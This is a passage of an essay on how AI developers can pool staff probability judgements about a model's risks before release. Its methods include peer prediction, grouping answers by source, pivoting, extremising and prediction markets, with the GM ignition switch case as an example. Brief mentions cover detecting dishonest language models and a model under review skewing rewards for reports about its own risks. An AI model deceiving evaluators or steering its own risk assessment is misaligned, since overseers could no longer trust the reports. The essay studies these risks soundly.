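Experiments on peer prediction have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which people reported truthfully and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers. In one of the favourable studies, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Dražen Prelec surveyed researchers about questionable research practices. This study is probably the closest to a staff survey before a release, since the researchers were asked to admit things that could embarrass them. Srinivasan and colleagues also describe the evidence as limited and mixed, and say that the results depend on details such as whether an uninformative equilibrium is available.

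Spot checks have a better record in regular use, though only for a narrow kind of task. Gao and colleagues report that the version with fixed payments worked well over three years of peer grading in a large university class. Students grade many similar assignments, and a teaching assistant can produce a trustworthy mark for any of them. A team reviewing thousands of test conversations is in a similar situation, but a committee judging an unfamiliar risk is not.

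No AI developer appears to have said publicly that it pays its staff by any of these methods. Little may be lost if none do, because staff at one company can easily coordinate. A developer that wants to try paying for reports would do best to start with spot checks on a large set of conversations, and to collect opinions about the release as a whole without tying pay to them.

Researchers have also applied peer prediction to language models, scoring each model's answers by how much they help predict other models' answers. In one set of experiments, these scores identified dishonest models better than a language model judge did when the model being assessed was much more capable than the one assessing it. A developer might therefore want to add several models to its group of reviewers, or have a model judge how well one employee's written comments predict another's. But models trained on much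 the same text are likely to make the same mistakes, and those shared mistakes could earn them high scores. The developer should also keep the model up for release out of both roles, because it would otherwise influence which reports about its own risks earn money.

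## Pooling answers when respondents share evidence

Suppose a developer put the chance that a new model is harmful at 10% before any testing, and its training, evaluation and product teams then each honestly report 25%. The average of the reports is 25%, but the correct combined estimate could be as high as 75%, depending on how much of their evidence the teams share.

As with the tester's alarm earlier, moving from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 25% means that each team's evidence has tripled the odds. If each team has separate evidence, and the three pieces are conditionally independent, their likelihood ratios multiply:

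1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/9 = 3.

Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 75%. If all three teams have read the same evaluation and nothing else, the company has only one piece of evidence, and the odds are

1/9 × 3 = 1/3,

which is 25%. If two teams read the same evaluation and the third has evidence of its own, the answer is 50%.

The answer can be 75% even when no team believes more than 25%, because each team has seen only a third of the evidence, and anyone who had seen all of it would be far more worried. The three reports are the same in every case, so no formula that uses only the reports can give the right answer in all of them. The organisers also have to find out what evidence each report was based on.

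### Why more respondents soon stop helping

Averaging does reduce random mistakes, for example when staff estimate how many serious incidents the company will log next month. How much it helps depends on whether people make the same mistakes. Suppose each of n people makes an error with variance σ², and any two people's errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors has n terms for individuals and n(n − 1) terms for pairs:

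nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ².

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n.

As n grows, the second term shrinks to zero but the first doesn't change. However many people answer, the variance never falls below ρσ².

The effective sample size is the number of people with uncorrelated errors whose average answer would be as accurate as the respondents' average. For n respondents whose errors have a positive pairwise correlation ρ, it is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), which never exceeds 1/ρ.

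| Respondents | Effective number if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.3 | If ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 16 | 6.4 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 130 | 130 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Limit | none | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Anthropic surveyed 16 people about Claude Opus 4.6 and later 130 about their productivity. Nobody has published the correlation between such answers, but if it were 0.3, the larger group would be only slightly more informative than the smaller one. Adding one person who has seen different evidence would probably help more than adding a hundred who have read the same summary. Jack Soll, a decision researcher at Duke University, says in the Fuqua School of Business's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* that averaging works when some estimates are too high and others too low, which requires people with different information and training.

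### How the overlap arises

Much of the overlap in the evidence a company's staff see is deliberate. Everyone receives the same evaluation summary and watches the same dashboard, and managers tell their teams which results matter. Staff with similar training may also overlook the same problems.

AI tools can also make respondents' evidence overlap. If Ana and Farah each ask the same language model to summarise the incident log, an incident that the model leaves out will be missing from both their answers. This overlap is easy to miss because each may sincerely say that she went through the log herself.

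The organisers can also create overlap when they ask the question. According to an August 2026 abstract on Duke University's website, advice is most useful when advisers form their own judgements, but people seeking advice sometimes reveal their preliminary conclusion first. A release manager would do this by sending out the survey with a note that the model "looks good so far".

The best measurement of overlap inside a company comes from Google's first prediction market. Cowgill and colleagues had each trader's desk location, a record of office moves, the organisation chart and a survey of whom people asked for advice. For each trade, they checked whether the buyer was closer than the seller to colleagues who already held the same contract.

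Desk location was one of the best predictors of how people traded. A trader was 12% to 20% more likely to take one side of a trade if a colleague ten feet away had bet that way. A five-foot wall between two desks made no difference, but the effect faded with distance. People on different floors of a building traded no more alike than people in different cities.

Sitting together was probably part of the reason that neighbours at Google traded alike. Google's US staff changed offices about every 90 days, so Cowgill and colleagues could compare people's trades with those of their past, current and future neighbours. People traded like their current neighbours and those they had sat near three months earlier, but hardly like those they would sit near three months later. If Google had simply seated like-minded people together, their trades would probably have been similar before the move too.

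People who shared a manager three levels below a senior vice president, and so usually worked on the same broad set of products, also made more similar trades. So did professional contacts, but friendship was not a strong predictor. Of the demographic similarities, only a shared native language other than English was linked to similar trades. The demographic results give little support to the worry about hiring, but the study did not measure how people had learned to evaluate software.

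Many of the questions traded at Google were peripheral to people's jobs, so colleagues may have discussed them only when they sat near each other. Opinions about a model's risks might depend more on people's teams and the documents they read than on where they sit. Traders who made similar trades weren't necessarily wrong, since one may have told the other a true and important fact, but it would be a mistake to count that fact twice.

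### When people follow earlier answers

People can also give the same answer even if each began with different evidence. An information cascade occurs when people sensibly set aside their own evidence because of what others have already said. In the standard example, a model is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and each employee privately sees one sign that points to the truth two times out of three. They then take turns at a meeting saying "harmful" or "harmless".

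1. Ana's sign points to harmless, so she says "harmless".
2. Ben's sign also points to harmless, and he agrees. If it had pointed the other way, the two signs would have cancelled out, and we assume he would have followed his own.
3. Dara's sign points to harmful. But she can work out that Ana and Ben both saw reassuring signs. Two signs against one leave a 67% chance that the model is harmless, so she says "harmless" too.
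4. Eli learns nothing from Dara's answer, because she would have said the same whatever she had seen. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

Nobody has made a mistake, but the group has used only two signs. The first two people both see a misleading sign 1/9 of the time and both see a correct one 4/9 of the time. Otherwise their answers cancel out and the next two start afresh. The cascade is therefore wrong one time in five, however large the meeting. If 21 employees answered separately and the company took a majority vote, the result would be wrong about 6% of the time.

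Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt reported cascades of this kind in laboratory experiments in 1997. Asking for percentages makes cascades less likely. In the example, Dara would put the chance of harm at 33%. She would have said 11% if her sign had been reassuring, so Eli could tell from her answer what she had seen. This works only if she doesn't round her answer to match everyone else's.

### Separate first answers

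The simplest way to prevent a cascade is to collect everyone's answers before anyone sees another person's answer or a market price.

Scientific American's *Hive Mind* mentions research in which groups did worse when their members could communicate, presumably because their errors became correlated. *Information-Pooling in Wisdom of Crowds Judgments* (Hastie, Burrows and Xia, 2016) reports that most tests have found no dramatic advantage for groups that share information before they judge. It adds that sharing should help under some conditions, and a company where one person has read the incident log may well meet them. That is a reason to have staff discuss their answers after first giving them separately, as the IDEA protocol does.

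Collecting answers separately does not remove errors that respondents share because they read the same material beforehand. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) describes an experiment in which some groups' first answers were all off in the same direction. Members of groups with a stronger shared bias made larger errors and earned less, even after accounting for each person's own bias. They also gave more weight to what their peers said. If staff have all read the same flawed evaluation, discussing it may therefore increase their confidence in it.

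### Grouping answers by source

The most direct remedy is to ask people what they relied on. Exchanging probabilities alone can't combine information efficiently when the information overlaps, as *Tell Me Why* (2025) points out in making the case for collecting people's reasons as well. The organisers can use the list of sources from the survey as follows:

1. Tell everyone the prior and ask for their own probability.
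2. Ask which sources moved them away from the prior.
3. Put people who relied on the same source into one group, and average their answers to get one probability for that source.
4. Convert each group's probability into a likelihood ratio by dividing its odds by the prior odds.
5. Multiply the prior odds by one ratio for each source.

Suppose the prior is again 10%. Five people have read a reassuring evaluation and report 5%, while Farah has read only the incident log and reports 40%. The likelihood ratio is about 0.47 for the evaluation and 6 for the log. Multiplying all six people's ratios gives 1.6%, because the same evaluation counts five times. Counting the evaluation once gives 24%. A plain average gives 10.8%, which would suggest the company had learned almost nothing.

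But if Farah has also read the evaluation, her 40% already reflects it. If the other five know nothing beyond the evaluation, the right answer is 40%, and even the grouped calculation counts the evaluation twice. The organisers should therefore separate out anyone who has seen several sources, or ask what they would have said without the shared one.

The procedure has other weaknesses. People may not remember what influenced them, and two documents with different titles may rest on the same test run. Multiplying ratios also assumes that separate sources are conditionally independent, an assumption that fails when two facts matter only in combination. Still, the procedure is probably the best method for a small group, because a decision-maker can see which source produced each part of the result and ask to read that source.

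### Asking what everyone knows

In *Forecasting Uncertain Events with Small Groups*, Chen, Fine and Huberman (2001) of Hewlett-Packard tested what happens when an organiser multiplies people's probabilities, first with separate evidence and then with some shared evidence. They ran five sessions of eight to thirteen Stanford students. In every round the researchers secretly drew one of ten outcomes. They filled an urn with three balls for that outcome and one for each of the others, and each student privately saw a few random draws. The students then spread 100 tickets over the ten outcomes and earned money under a logarithmic scoring rule.

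For each outcome, the researchers multiplied all the students' probabilities together, then rescaled the results to add up to 100%. This is correct if the outcomes start out equally likely, the draws are conditionally independent and everyone reports honestly. They also adjusted for each student's attitude to risk, which they estimated from an earlier market among the same students.

The researchers compared each forecast with that of someone who had seen every draw, using a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. A forecast that uses no information and gives every outcome 10% has a distance of 100%. The adjusted forecasts had distances between 14% and 28%, compared with 62% to 84% for the market's. Even the best student in each session did worse than the combined forecast.

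In *Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases in Small Group Predictions* (Chen, Fine and Huberman, 2002), several students could see some of the same draws. The researchers also asked each student, "What do we all know?" Students answered by spreading another 100 tickets, and earned more the more closely these matched someone else's. The researchers then divided each student's own probabilities by their "all know" probabilities before multiplying the results across students, to avoid counting shared draws repeatedly. The table gives the distances, where lower is better.

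| What each student saw | Market | Multiplied without correction | Corrected with students' answers | Corrected with the true shared draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 private draws, 2 shared by all | 64% | 157% | 62% | 21% |
| The same, with another group | 69% | 205% | 56% | 18% |
| 3 private draws, 1 shared by all | 81% | 152% | 43% | 22% |
| 3 private draws, 1 shared by half the group | 53% | 60% | 50% | 44% |
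| 3 private draws, 1 of two different shared draws | 52% | 58% | 66% | 31% |

In three of the five sessions, multiplying without a correction gave a worse forecast than using no information. A single shared draw was enough to cause this. Correcting with the students' answers usually removed most of the error, and the corrected forecast beat the market in four sessions. However, the correction made the forecast worse when there were two different shared draws.

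The same question can separate the two extreme cases in the opening example. Each team gives its own probability and the probability it would hold if it knew only what all three teams know. A variant of the Hewlett-Packard formula counts the shared evidence once, and for a yes-or-no question it becomes

pooled odds = shared odds × (own odds ÷ shared odds) × (own odds ÷ shared odds) × …,

with one bracket for each team. If the teams have separate evidence, the shared probability is the prior of 10%, each bracket is 3 and the result is 75%. If they have all read the same evaluation, the shared probability is 25%, each bracket is 1 and the result is 25%. But if only two teams have read it, they don't count it as something everyone knows, and the formula gives 75% when the right answer is 50%.

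This partial overlap is normal in a company. The students also had an easier task than staff would, because their screens marked which draws were public, while an employee has to guess what other teams have read. Even so, the last two columns of the table suggest that the students reported shared evidence rather poorly. Paying people to match each other's answers also lets them settle on an uninformative one.

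The market's accuracy was fairly steady across all ten sessions, whether or not students shared evidence, and Chen and colleagues see this as a strength. But in *Pari-mutuel information aggregation mechanisms with public knowledge*, Bullen and McKenzie tested markets in which the winners split the pool of bets, and found that a mixture of public and private information biased the result.

### Predicting the average

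Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, ask people for two things they may find easier to judge: their own estimate and the average of everyone else's. People who have only the shared evidence expect others to answer much as they do, while people who also have private evidence expect others to stay closer to what the shared evidence suggests. The average estimate therefore differs from the average prediction in the direction of the private evidence.

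Suppose documents that all staff have read suggest 20 serious incidents next month, but the true expected number is 40. Half the staff have only the documents and say 20. The others each have private evidence too, which they weight at 60%, and their answers average 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 40 = 32. The overall average is 26.

The people without private evidence predict an average of 20. Those with private evidence estimate about 32 on average, so they expect others with private evidence to say 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 32 = 27.2 and the rest to say 20, for an average of 23.6. The average of all the predictions is 21.8, which is 4.2 below the average estimate.

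The method, called pivoting, moves the estimate further in that direction. The cautious version, the minimal pivot, adds the gap once and gives 30.2. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, adds it twice:

3 × average estimate − 2 × average prediction = 34.4.

If the organisers knew that half the staff had private evidence and gave it a weight of 60%, they could divide the gap by 0.5 × 0.6 and recover exactly 40. They seldom know this, and a wrong guess can make the correction far too large. Rilling proves that, within this model and for a large group, adding up to twice the gap never gives a larger expected squared error than the plain average. Adding more than twice the gap could.

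Asking more people won't remove the bias in the average, and neither will asking only those with private evidence. In the example they would still average 32, because each of them also relies on the shared documents. Peker (2022) derives this result in *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem* and suggests paying everyone for the accuracy of the group's average, which gives people with private evidence a reason to exaggerate that evidence.

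The exaggeration can be large. Suppose five people estimate the number of heads in 100 flips of a biased coin. All of them have seen ten flips that suggest 40, and one has seen another ten that suggest 60. She believes 50, but she must report 90 to bring the group's average to 50. In Peker's experiments, people in her position did exaggerate on average. A developer could use this method only for questions whose answers later become known, and would lose its record of what each person believed.

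The evidence for pivoting is broader. Rilling compared methods on twelve datasets on calorie counts, grocery prices, biased coins, basketball games and trivia. The neutral pivot had a smaller typical error than the plain average on all twelve, and the difference was significant on ten. The error was about 13% smaller for grocery prices and 27% smaller for one set of coins. For basketball games, the only real future events in the data, it was just 1% to 3% smaller.

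One of the coin experiments is closer to the situation in a company, because everyone with extra information had seen the same extra flips, much as several engineers might have read the same training log. Rilling's guarantee doesn't cover this case. Pivoting reduced the error by about 8% in the experiment, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

Pivoting is poorly suited to rare harms. In their coin experiment, Palley and Soll found that the minimal pivot helped most when the true probability was near 50% and least when it was near 0% or 100%. They suspect that people assume coins are roughly fair and so pull their answers towards 50%. A pivot can also produce impossible results. If staff put the chance of a harm at 2% on average but expect others to say 4%, the minimal pivot gives 0% and the neutral pivot gives −2%. Rilling cut off such results at 0% or 100%, but a zero produced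 this way isn't evidence that the harm can't happen.

### The "surprisingly popular" answer

For questions with a few possible answers, *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. The Bayesian Truth Serum makes the same comparison, but uses it to set a payment instead of selecting an answer.

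Suppose a survey asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large, famous city. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, and they expect many others to get it wrong. Say 65% answer yes, but people predicted on average that 75% would (invented figures). "No" is then surprisingly popular, with 35% of answers instead of the predicted 25%, so the method picks it even though most people said yes.

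According to MIT News, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote in tests on state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices. These questions already had answers. Researchers had made only limited use of the method to predict future events before *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) tested it on football, basketball and the 2018 US midterm elections.

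Like the Bayesian Truth Serum, the method can fail when only Farah knows about a problem, because her warning may be less popular than staff predicted. The method also gives an answer rather than a probability. If everyone thinks a catastrophe has a 5% chance, everyone should answer "no", and the company can't tell whether the risk is 5% or 0.1%.

A developer should be especially careful with the method if it adds AI models to its panel, because *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) found that the method did worse than an ordinary majority vote when the respondents were language models.

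### Making the average more extreme

Forecasters often extremise an average, which means moving it further from 50%. They reason that each person is cautious because they lack the others' evidence, so the average is too cautious as well. A common method is to raise the odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%.

In the opening example, this moves the answer the wrong way. The average is 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, and squaring gives 1 to 9, which is 10%. The teams' evidence has been pointing towards harm all along, but the formula treats any answer below 50% as a reason for reassurance. For a rare harm, the organisers should measure from the prior:

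pooled odds = prior odds × (average likelihood ratio)^k.

The formula, where k is the number of separate sources, gives 25% for one source, 50% for two and 75% for three, so the organisers have to know how much evidence the teams share before they can choose k. If they set k to 3 when everyone has read the same evaluation, they will report 75% when the evidence supports 25%. The uncorrected Hewlett-Packard forecasts contained the same error, because k was in effect the number of students.

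Palley and Soll note that extremising should help most when the true probability is close to 0% or 100%, where pivoting helps least. But the usual formula with a power of 2 turns an average of 3% into 0.1%. This may be right if people type 3% only because smaller numbers feel strange, but it could be dangerous if one of the averaged answers is a well-founded warning. When the organisers can't establish k, reporting the results for several values would be more honest than choosing one.

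### Signs that answers overlap

The organisers can look for signs of shared evidence in the answers themselves, starting with answers that are more alike than independent signals would be likely to produce. For example, if twelve testers each raise an alarm 60% of the time with a harmful model and 20% of the time with a harmless one, and their signals are conditionally independent, all twelve will agree less than 7% of the time in either case. Unanimity would therefore be a good reason to ask whether they had discussed the model or read the same notes. With only three testers, unanimity would be common and would be much weaker evidence of this.

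Sorting the answers by team also helps. If four evaluators say 4%, 5%, 5% and 6%, and four product staff say 18%, 20%, 20% and 22%, the company may have two independent sources rather than eight. The organisers can shuffle the team labels many times and see how often chance produces answers this similar within each group. They can do the same for manager, office or AI tool.

Respondents' written reasons can reveal shared evidence better than their numbers can. Several respondents may have good reason to cite the same test result, but if three repeat a figure the evaluation team has since corrected, they almost certainly got it from the same document. Identical phrases are weaker evidence of a shared source, because people who used the same AI tool to edit their comments may use the same wording even if they saw different evidence.

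None of these signs proves that respondents relied on the same evidence. People may agree because each has separately seen strong evidence, and they may disagree even when they share evidence. When answers are close, the organisers should ask respondents about their sources rather than exclude anyone.

If the company has asked the same staff about earlier releases, it can also estimate ρ from the questions that have resolved. Two people's errors are correlated when their estimates have repeatedly been wrong in the same direction. Estimating ρ this way requires many resolved questions, and an estimate based on delays and user numbers may not apply to a new kind of harm.

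## Finding risks that appear only when two groups' facts are joined

Grouping answers by source stops a company from counting the same evidence twice, but the company can still miss a risk that depends on facts from two teams. People who know only one of these facts, such as the earlier reward signal or memory feature, may all honestly report a low probability, and pooling their reports can leave the estimate far too low.

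Suppose a developer is about to release a model that edits customers' files (the numbers in this example are invented). Ana, who helped train the model, knows whether a late change left it prone to deleting files it classifies as redundant. Goran, who knows the customers' plans, knows whether a large customer will run the model on live data without backups. These two possibilities are independent, and each has a 10% chance of being true. If both are true, the chance of serious data loss within a month is 60%. Otherwise it is 1%.

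Both facts are true 1% of the time, so the prior probability of an incident is

0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0159, or 1.6%.

Now suppose both really are true. Ana knows about the training change but still gives the customer's plan a 10% chance, so her honest estimate is

0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.069, or 6.9%.

Goran reasons the same way about the training change and also says 6.9%. The average of the two is 6.9%. If the organisers multiply likelihood ratios instead, they start from prior odds of 0.0162. Each report has odds of 0.0741, which is 4.59 times as high, so the pooled odds are

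0.0162 × 4.59 × 4.59 = 0.34,

or a probability of about 25%. The right answer is 60%, because both facts are true.

Multiplying fails because the facts are independent of each other but not conditionally independent. When an incident happens, Ana's fact is true 43% of the time, but this rises to 87% if Goran's fact is also true, because few incidents happen with only one of the two. When no incident happens, the figure falls from 9.5% to 4.3% if Goran's fact is true. If the facts were conditionally independent, Goran's would change neither figure. For someone who already knows Goran's fact, Ana's therefore has a likelihood ratio of 87/4.3, or about 20. Multiplying that person's odds of 0.0741 by 20 gives odds of 1.5, or a probability of 60%.

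Extremising from the prior doesn't solve this either. To get 60%, the organisers would have to set the number of separate sources to three, even though they asked only two people.

The example also makes the task easier for Ana and Goran by assuming that both know what happens when the two facts coincide. In a company, it's possible that nobody has this third piece of knowledge.

### The General Motors ignition switch

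In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began to recall Chevrolet Cobalts and other small cars with a faulty ignition switch. A slight nudge could turn the key from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving, which stalled the engine and disabled the airbags. GM has acknowledged 15 deaths. Its board asked Anton Valukas, a former US attorney, to find out why the recall had taken more than a decade, and his team interviewed over 230 witnesses.

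The table shows how the knowledge was divided at three points.

| Who | What they knew | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and committees looking into stalls, 2004–05 | The key could slip to "accessory" and stall a moving car | The airbags would then fail to deploy |
| Staff looking into airbag failures, from 2007 | Airbags had not deployed in a number of Cobalt crashes | The known switch problem was the cause |
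| Executives considering a recall, December 2013 | Engineers had found a defect in the switch | People had died |

The engineers who looked into the stalls knew the first fact well. In February 2005, GM even told its dealers to advise customers to take unnecessary items off their key chains. The next month, the engineers took possible solutions to a committee. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) explains that GM chose the committee's members from across the vehicle's systems so that they would notice when a problem affected other functions. Both of the "best solutions" on the committee's slides left the switch unchanged.

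For several years the engineers treated the stalls as an inconvenience, so they argued about whether a fix was worth the money. *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), given to the Senate, attributes this focus on cost to their failure to understand that they were dealing with a safety defect. The second fact followed from the way GM had designed its own cars, but the people who needed it didn't know it.

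The staff who investigated the airbags had the opposite problem. They knew about the crashes but did not connect them to the stalls, although GM's own databases held the information they needed. They also did not know that the engineer who originally approved the switch had authorised a stiffer one in 2006 without changing the part number. Airbag failures were much rarer in cars from the 2008 model year onwards, which should have led the investigators to suspect the switch. But they believed the switch was the same in every year, so the comparison confused them until an expert working for a victim's family took two switches apart in 2013.

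A Wisconsin state trooper and researchers at Indiana University, all outside GM, made the connection in 2007, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* (2014). It probably helped that the trooper was examining a fatal crash, where evidence of both halves of the problem was in one car. GM had his report on file that same year, but that did not ensure anyone would connect it with what its engineers knew. No engineer investigating the switches recalled seeing the report until 2014, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). The US road safety regulator also knew of the theory, and later admitted that it had discounted such findings or not fully investigated them, as IndustryWeek reports in *US Auto Regulator Admits Failures in GM Ignition Switch Case*.

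A survey that asked GM's staff for safety concerns would probably have missed the problem. Valukas testified that many people had information they didn't think had anything to do with safety until about 2009, according to the transcript of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016). When a GM engineer bumped the key with his knee on a test drive in 2005 and the car shut off, the company classified his report as an annoyance.

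One of Valukas's 90 recommendations has the same weakness. According to Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*, he proposed that employees certify every year that they have reported all their safety concerns. The engineers working on the stalls in 2005 could have signed such a statement in good faith. A developer should therefore also ask staff what the model does that it isn't supposed to do, even if it seems harmless.

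Unjoined facts explain only part of the GM case. By the spring of 2012, GM staff knew that the switch could stop the airbags from deploying, and the company did not tell the regulator for about 20 months. Prosecutors charged it with concealment, and it agreed to forfeit $900 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*). The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, wrote to Valukas that his report had omitted evidence that top management regarded stalling as a safety defect. If so, ignorance may not fully explain the early years either. But even someone who thought stalling was dangerous could have been unaware that the switch affected the airbags.

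AI developers do not appear to have published a case as clear as this one. The GPT-4o update is partly similar, because each change looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. But OpenAI has not described two teams that each had a separate warning, so the update is weak evidence about complementary facts.

### Why meetings miss what only one person knows

The obvious remedy is to have everyone meet. Psychologists have tested this since 1985 with hidden profiles, decision problems in which the best option looks inferior to each group member and is clearly best only when they combine what they know.

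Garold Stasser and William Titus ran the first of these experiments. Groups of four students chose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, and the other two had four each. In some groups every member read everything, and 83% of those groups chose A. In others, the researchers divided A's good points and B's bad points among the four members, so that B looked better to most of them. Together the members still had all the information, but only 24% of these groups chose A. In another version, members started split between B and C, and 12% of groups chose A.

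Discussion did no good at all in the divided groups. About a quarter of their members had preferred A before the meeting began.

In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies, with 3,189 groups, in a meta-analysis. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everyone had full information. They also mentioned far more of the information that all members shared than of the information only one member had, by two standard deviations. Groups that brought out more of their unshared information made better decisions. Whether they met in person or talked by computer made no difference.

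Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If each person who knows a fact has probability p of mentioning it, and n people know it, the chance that it comes up is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.3, a fact that all four members know comes up 76% of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. Farah's reading of the incident log can go unmentioned even if nobody hides anything.

Bringing up the fact may not be enough, because people can discount whatever doesn't fit the choice they arrived with. *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) therefore treats discussing information and processing it as separate problems. In its model, a group has to do both intensively enough and without bias. In a long meeting, a group might discuss the information thoroughly and still ignore Farah.

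These experiments differ from a release review because a group could find the right candidate by listing all the good and bad points and counting them. In the GM case, someone also had to realise that one fact made the other dangerous. The experiments are strong evidence that groups leave out unshared facts, but weaker evidence about whether a group would recognise a dangerous combination after hearing both facts. Recognising one is probably harder than the task the students failed.

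### Whether a market joins the facts

In theory, the price in a prediction market can rise from 1.6% to 60% without Ana and Goran speaking. Ana trades first and moves the price to 6.9%. Goran knows that she would have moved it to 1% if her fact had been false, so he concludes that her fact is true and moves the price to 60%.

In practice, Goran would need to know who had traded, what she might have known and how that relates to his own fact. Otherwise he sees a price of 6.9%, which equals his own estimate, and has no reason to trade. The market then settles at 6.9% and everyone appears to agree.

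*From Prediction Markets to Interpretable Collective Intelligence* (Osipov and Osipov, 2022) gives an example in which even a price that doesn't move can carry information. One of three equally likely outcomes, x, y or z, has occurred. Half the traders know it wasn't y, and the other half know it wasn't z. Everyone puts x at 50%, and no method of pooling those probabilities can improve on that. But suppose the traders submit their estimates at the same time and see only the mean. If y had occurred, the half who know whether it was y would have put x at 0%, and the mean would have been 25%. A mean of 50% therefore rules out y, and by the same reasoning z, so every trader can conclude that x occurred.

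Even perfect reasoning of this kind may fail with some contracts. Suppose a monitoring system misses harmful actions whenever the model and the monitor use different log formats. Each format is equally likely to be old or new, and each team knows only its own. The failure is an exclusive-or of these two facts, because it occurs if exactly one format is new. Whichever format a team has, it thinks the chance of a mismatch is 50%. Nobody has a reason to trade, so the price stays at 50% whether or not the formats match, although the two teams could settle the question by telling each other which format they use.

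In a 2012 paper, the economist Michael Ostrovsky worked out which contracts' prices can get stuck like this. It can happen if, under some prior, every trader expects the same value in every case they consider possible, yet their combined information implies a different value in some of those cases. He calls all other contracts separable, and proved that their prices approach the value implied by everyone's information, even when traders act strategically, provided they can keep trading.

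Ostrovsky also found a test for separability. For a given price, each trader is assigned a number for each thing they might have seen. The traders' numbers must add up to more than zero whenever the contract is really worth more than that price, and to less than zero whenever it is worth less. If such numbers exist for every price, the contract is separable.

The contract on data loss passes the test. For any price between 1% and 60%, each fact can score +1 if it is true and −3 if it is false. The sum is 2 when both are true, −2 when one is and −6 when neither is, so it is positive only when the contract is worth 60%. Prices outside that range are easy to check because the contract is never worth less than a price below the range or more than a price above it.

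The contract on log formats fails at 50%. The sum would have to be positive for new–old and old–new, and negative for new–new and old–old. Adding the sums for new–old and old–new uses each of the four numbers once, and so does adding the sums for new–new and old–old. Both additions therefore give the same total, which would have to be both positive and negative.

The market fails completely only if each format is equally likely to be old or new. If each had a 51% chance of being new, a team that knew its own was new would put the chance of a mismatch at 49%, and a team with the old format would put it at 51%. A trader could in principle infer what each team knows from such small price movements, but people in a real company would probably dismiss them as noise. A developer should therefore avoid relying on a single contract for any failure that comes from a mismatch between two teams' work.

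### When it pays to wait

Complementary facts create another problem for a market, because the person who trades last can earn the most. With the logarithmic market maker and b = 100, Ana expects to gain 5.0 points if she trades first and moves the price from 1.6% to 6.9%. If she lets Goran trade first, she expects to gain 9.6 points, almost twice as much. There is a 10% chance that his fact is true, in which case he moves the price to 6.9% and she can then move it to 60%, for an expected gain of 96 points. Otherwise he moves it to 1% and she has nothing to add.

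The two testers with conditionally independent alarms, whose prior was 10% and whose alarms each had a likelihood ratio of 3, have the opposite incentive, which is to trade first. Dara expects 9.2 points if she trades on an alarm before Eli and 8.3 if she trades after him, because his trade has often already revealed part of what she knows.

Goran has the same reason to wait as Ana. If the market closes at noon on Friday, both may wait until the last minute, and a release committee that checks the price on Thursday will see 1.6%.

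Yiling Chen, Stanko Dimitrov and colleagues studied such timing in *Gaming Prediction Markets* (2010) and found that traders whose signals are unconditionally independent, as Ana's and Goran's are, may gain by holding back as well as by bluffing. (A different Chen ran the Hewlett-Packard experiments.)

Chen and Bo Waggoner gave a more general answer in *Informational Substitutes*. They call signals substitutes if each adds less to the expected score when the others are already known, and complements if each adds more. Traders with substitutes hurry to reveal what they know, while traders with complements delay as long as they can. This makes a market less likely to find risks like the GM one, because traders have the most reason to withhold the facts that most need joining.

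Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues analysed one remedy, which is to shrink the payments over time. In the example, halving the payments for late trades would be just enough, because Ana would earn 4.8 points by waiting and 5.0 by trading at once. In a real case, the organisers can't work out the necessary discount without knowing how the facts interact, but a steep one does little harm if the decision is only a week away.

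Osipov and Osipov propose rewarding people for explaining their trades. A trader buys contracts and then publishes the reason. A random draw decides whether the contracts pay out, with a probability equal to the final price, so the trader gains if the explanation persuades others to push the price up. Ana would profit from telling Goran about the training change once she had traded on it. The design is theoretical, and it assumes that no single person can distort the final price, which is hard to guarantee with seven traders. A developer can still use the idea by asking everyone who makes a large trade to add a sentence explaining why.

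### Collecting the facts themselves

All these difficulties come from trying to pass facts through probabilities. A company has a simpler option, which is to ask for the facts. If it has already run a survey, it can add a second round:

1. Each person sends in the facts they know first-hand, one per line, together with their probability. They include odd behaviour that they consider harmless.
2. An organiser removes duplicates and sends the list to everyone, with the name of a person who can answer questions about each fact.
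3. Everyone looks for facts that change the meaning of their own, and writes down any pair that worries them.
4. Everyone privately gives a new probability.

Ana's line might read "deleted files it judged redundant in 3 of 200 test tasks", and Goran's might read "one large customer will run it on live data and has no backups". After seeing both lines, each should answer 60%. The organisers must not multiply these second answers, which would give 99%, because both now rest on the same evidence.

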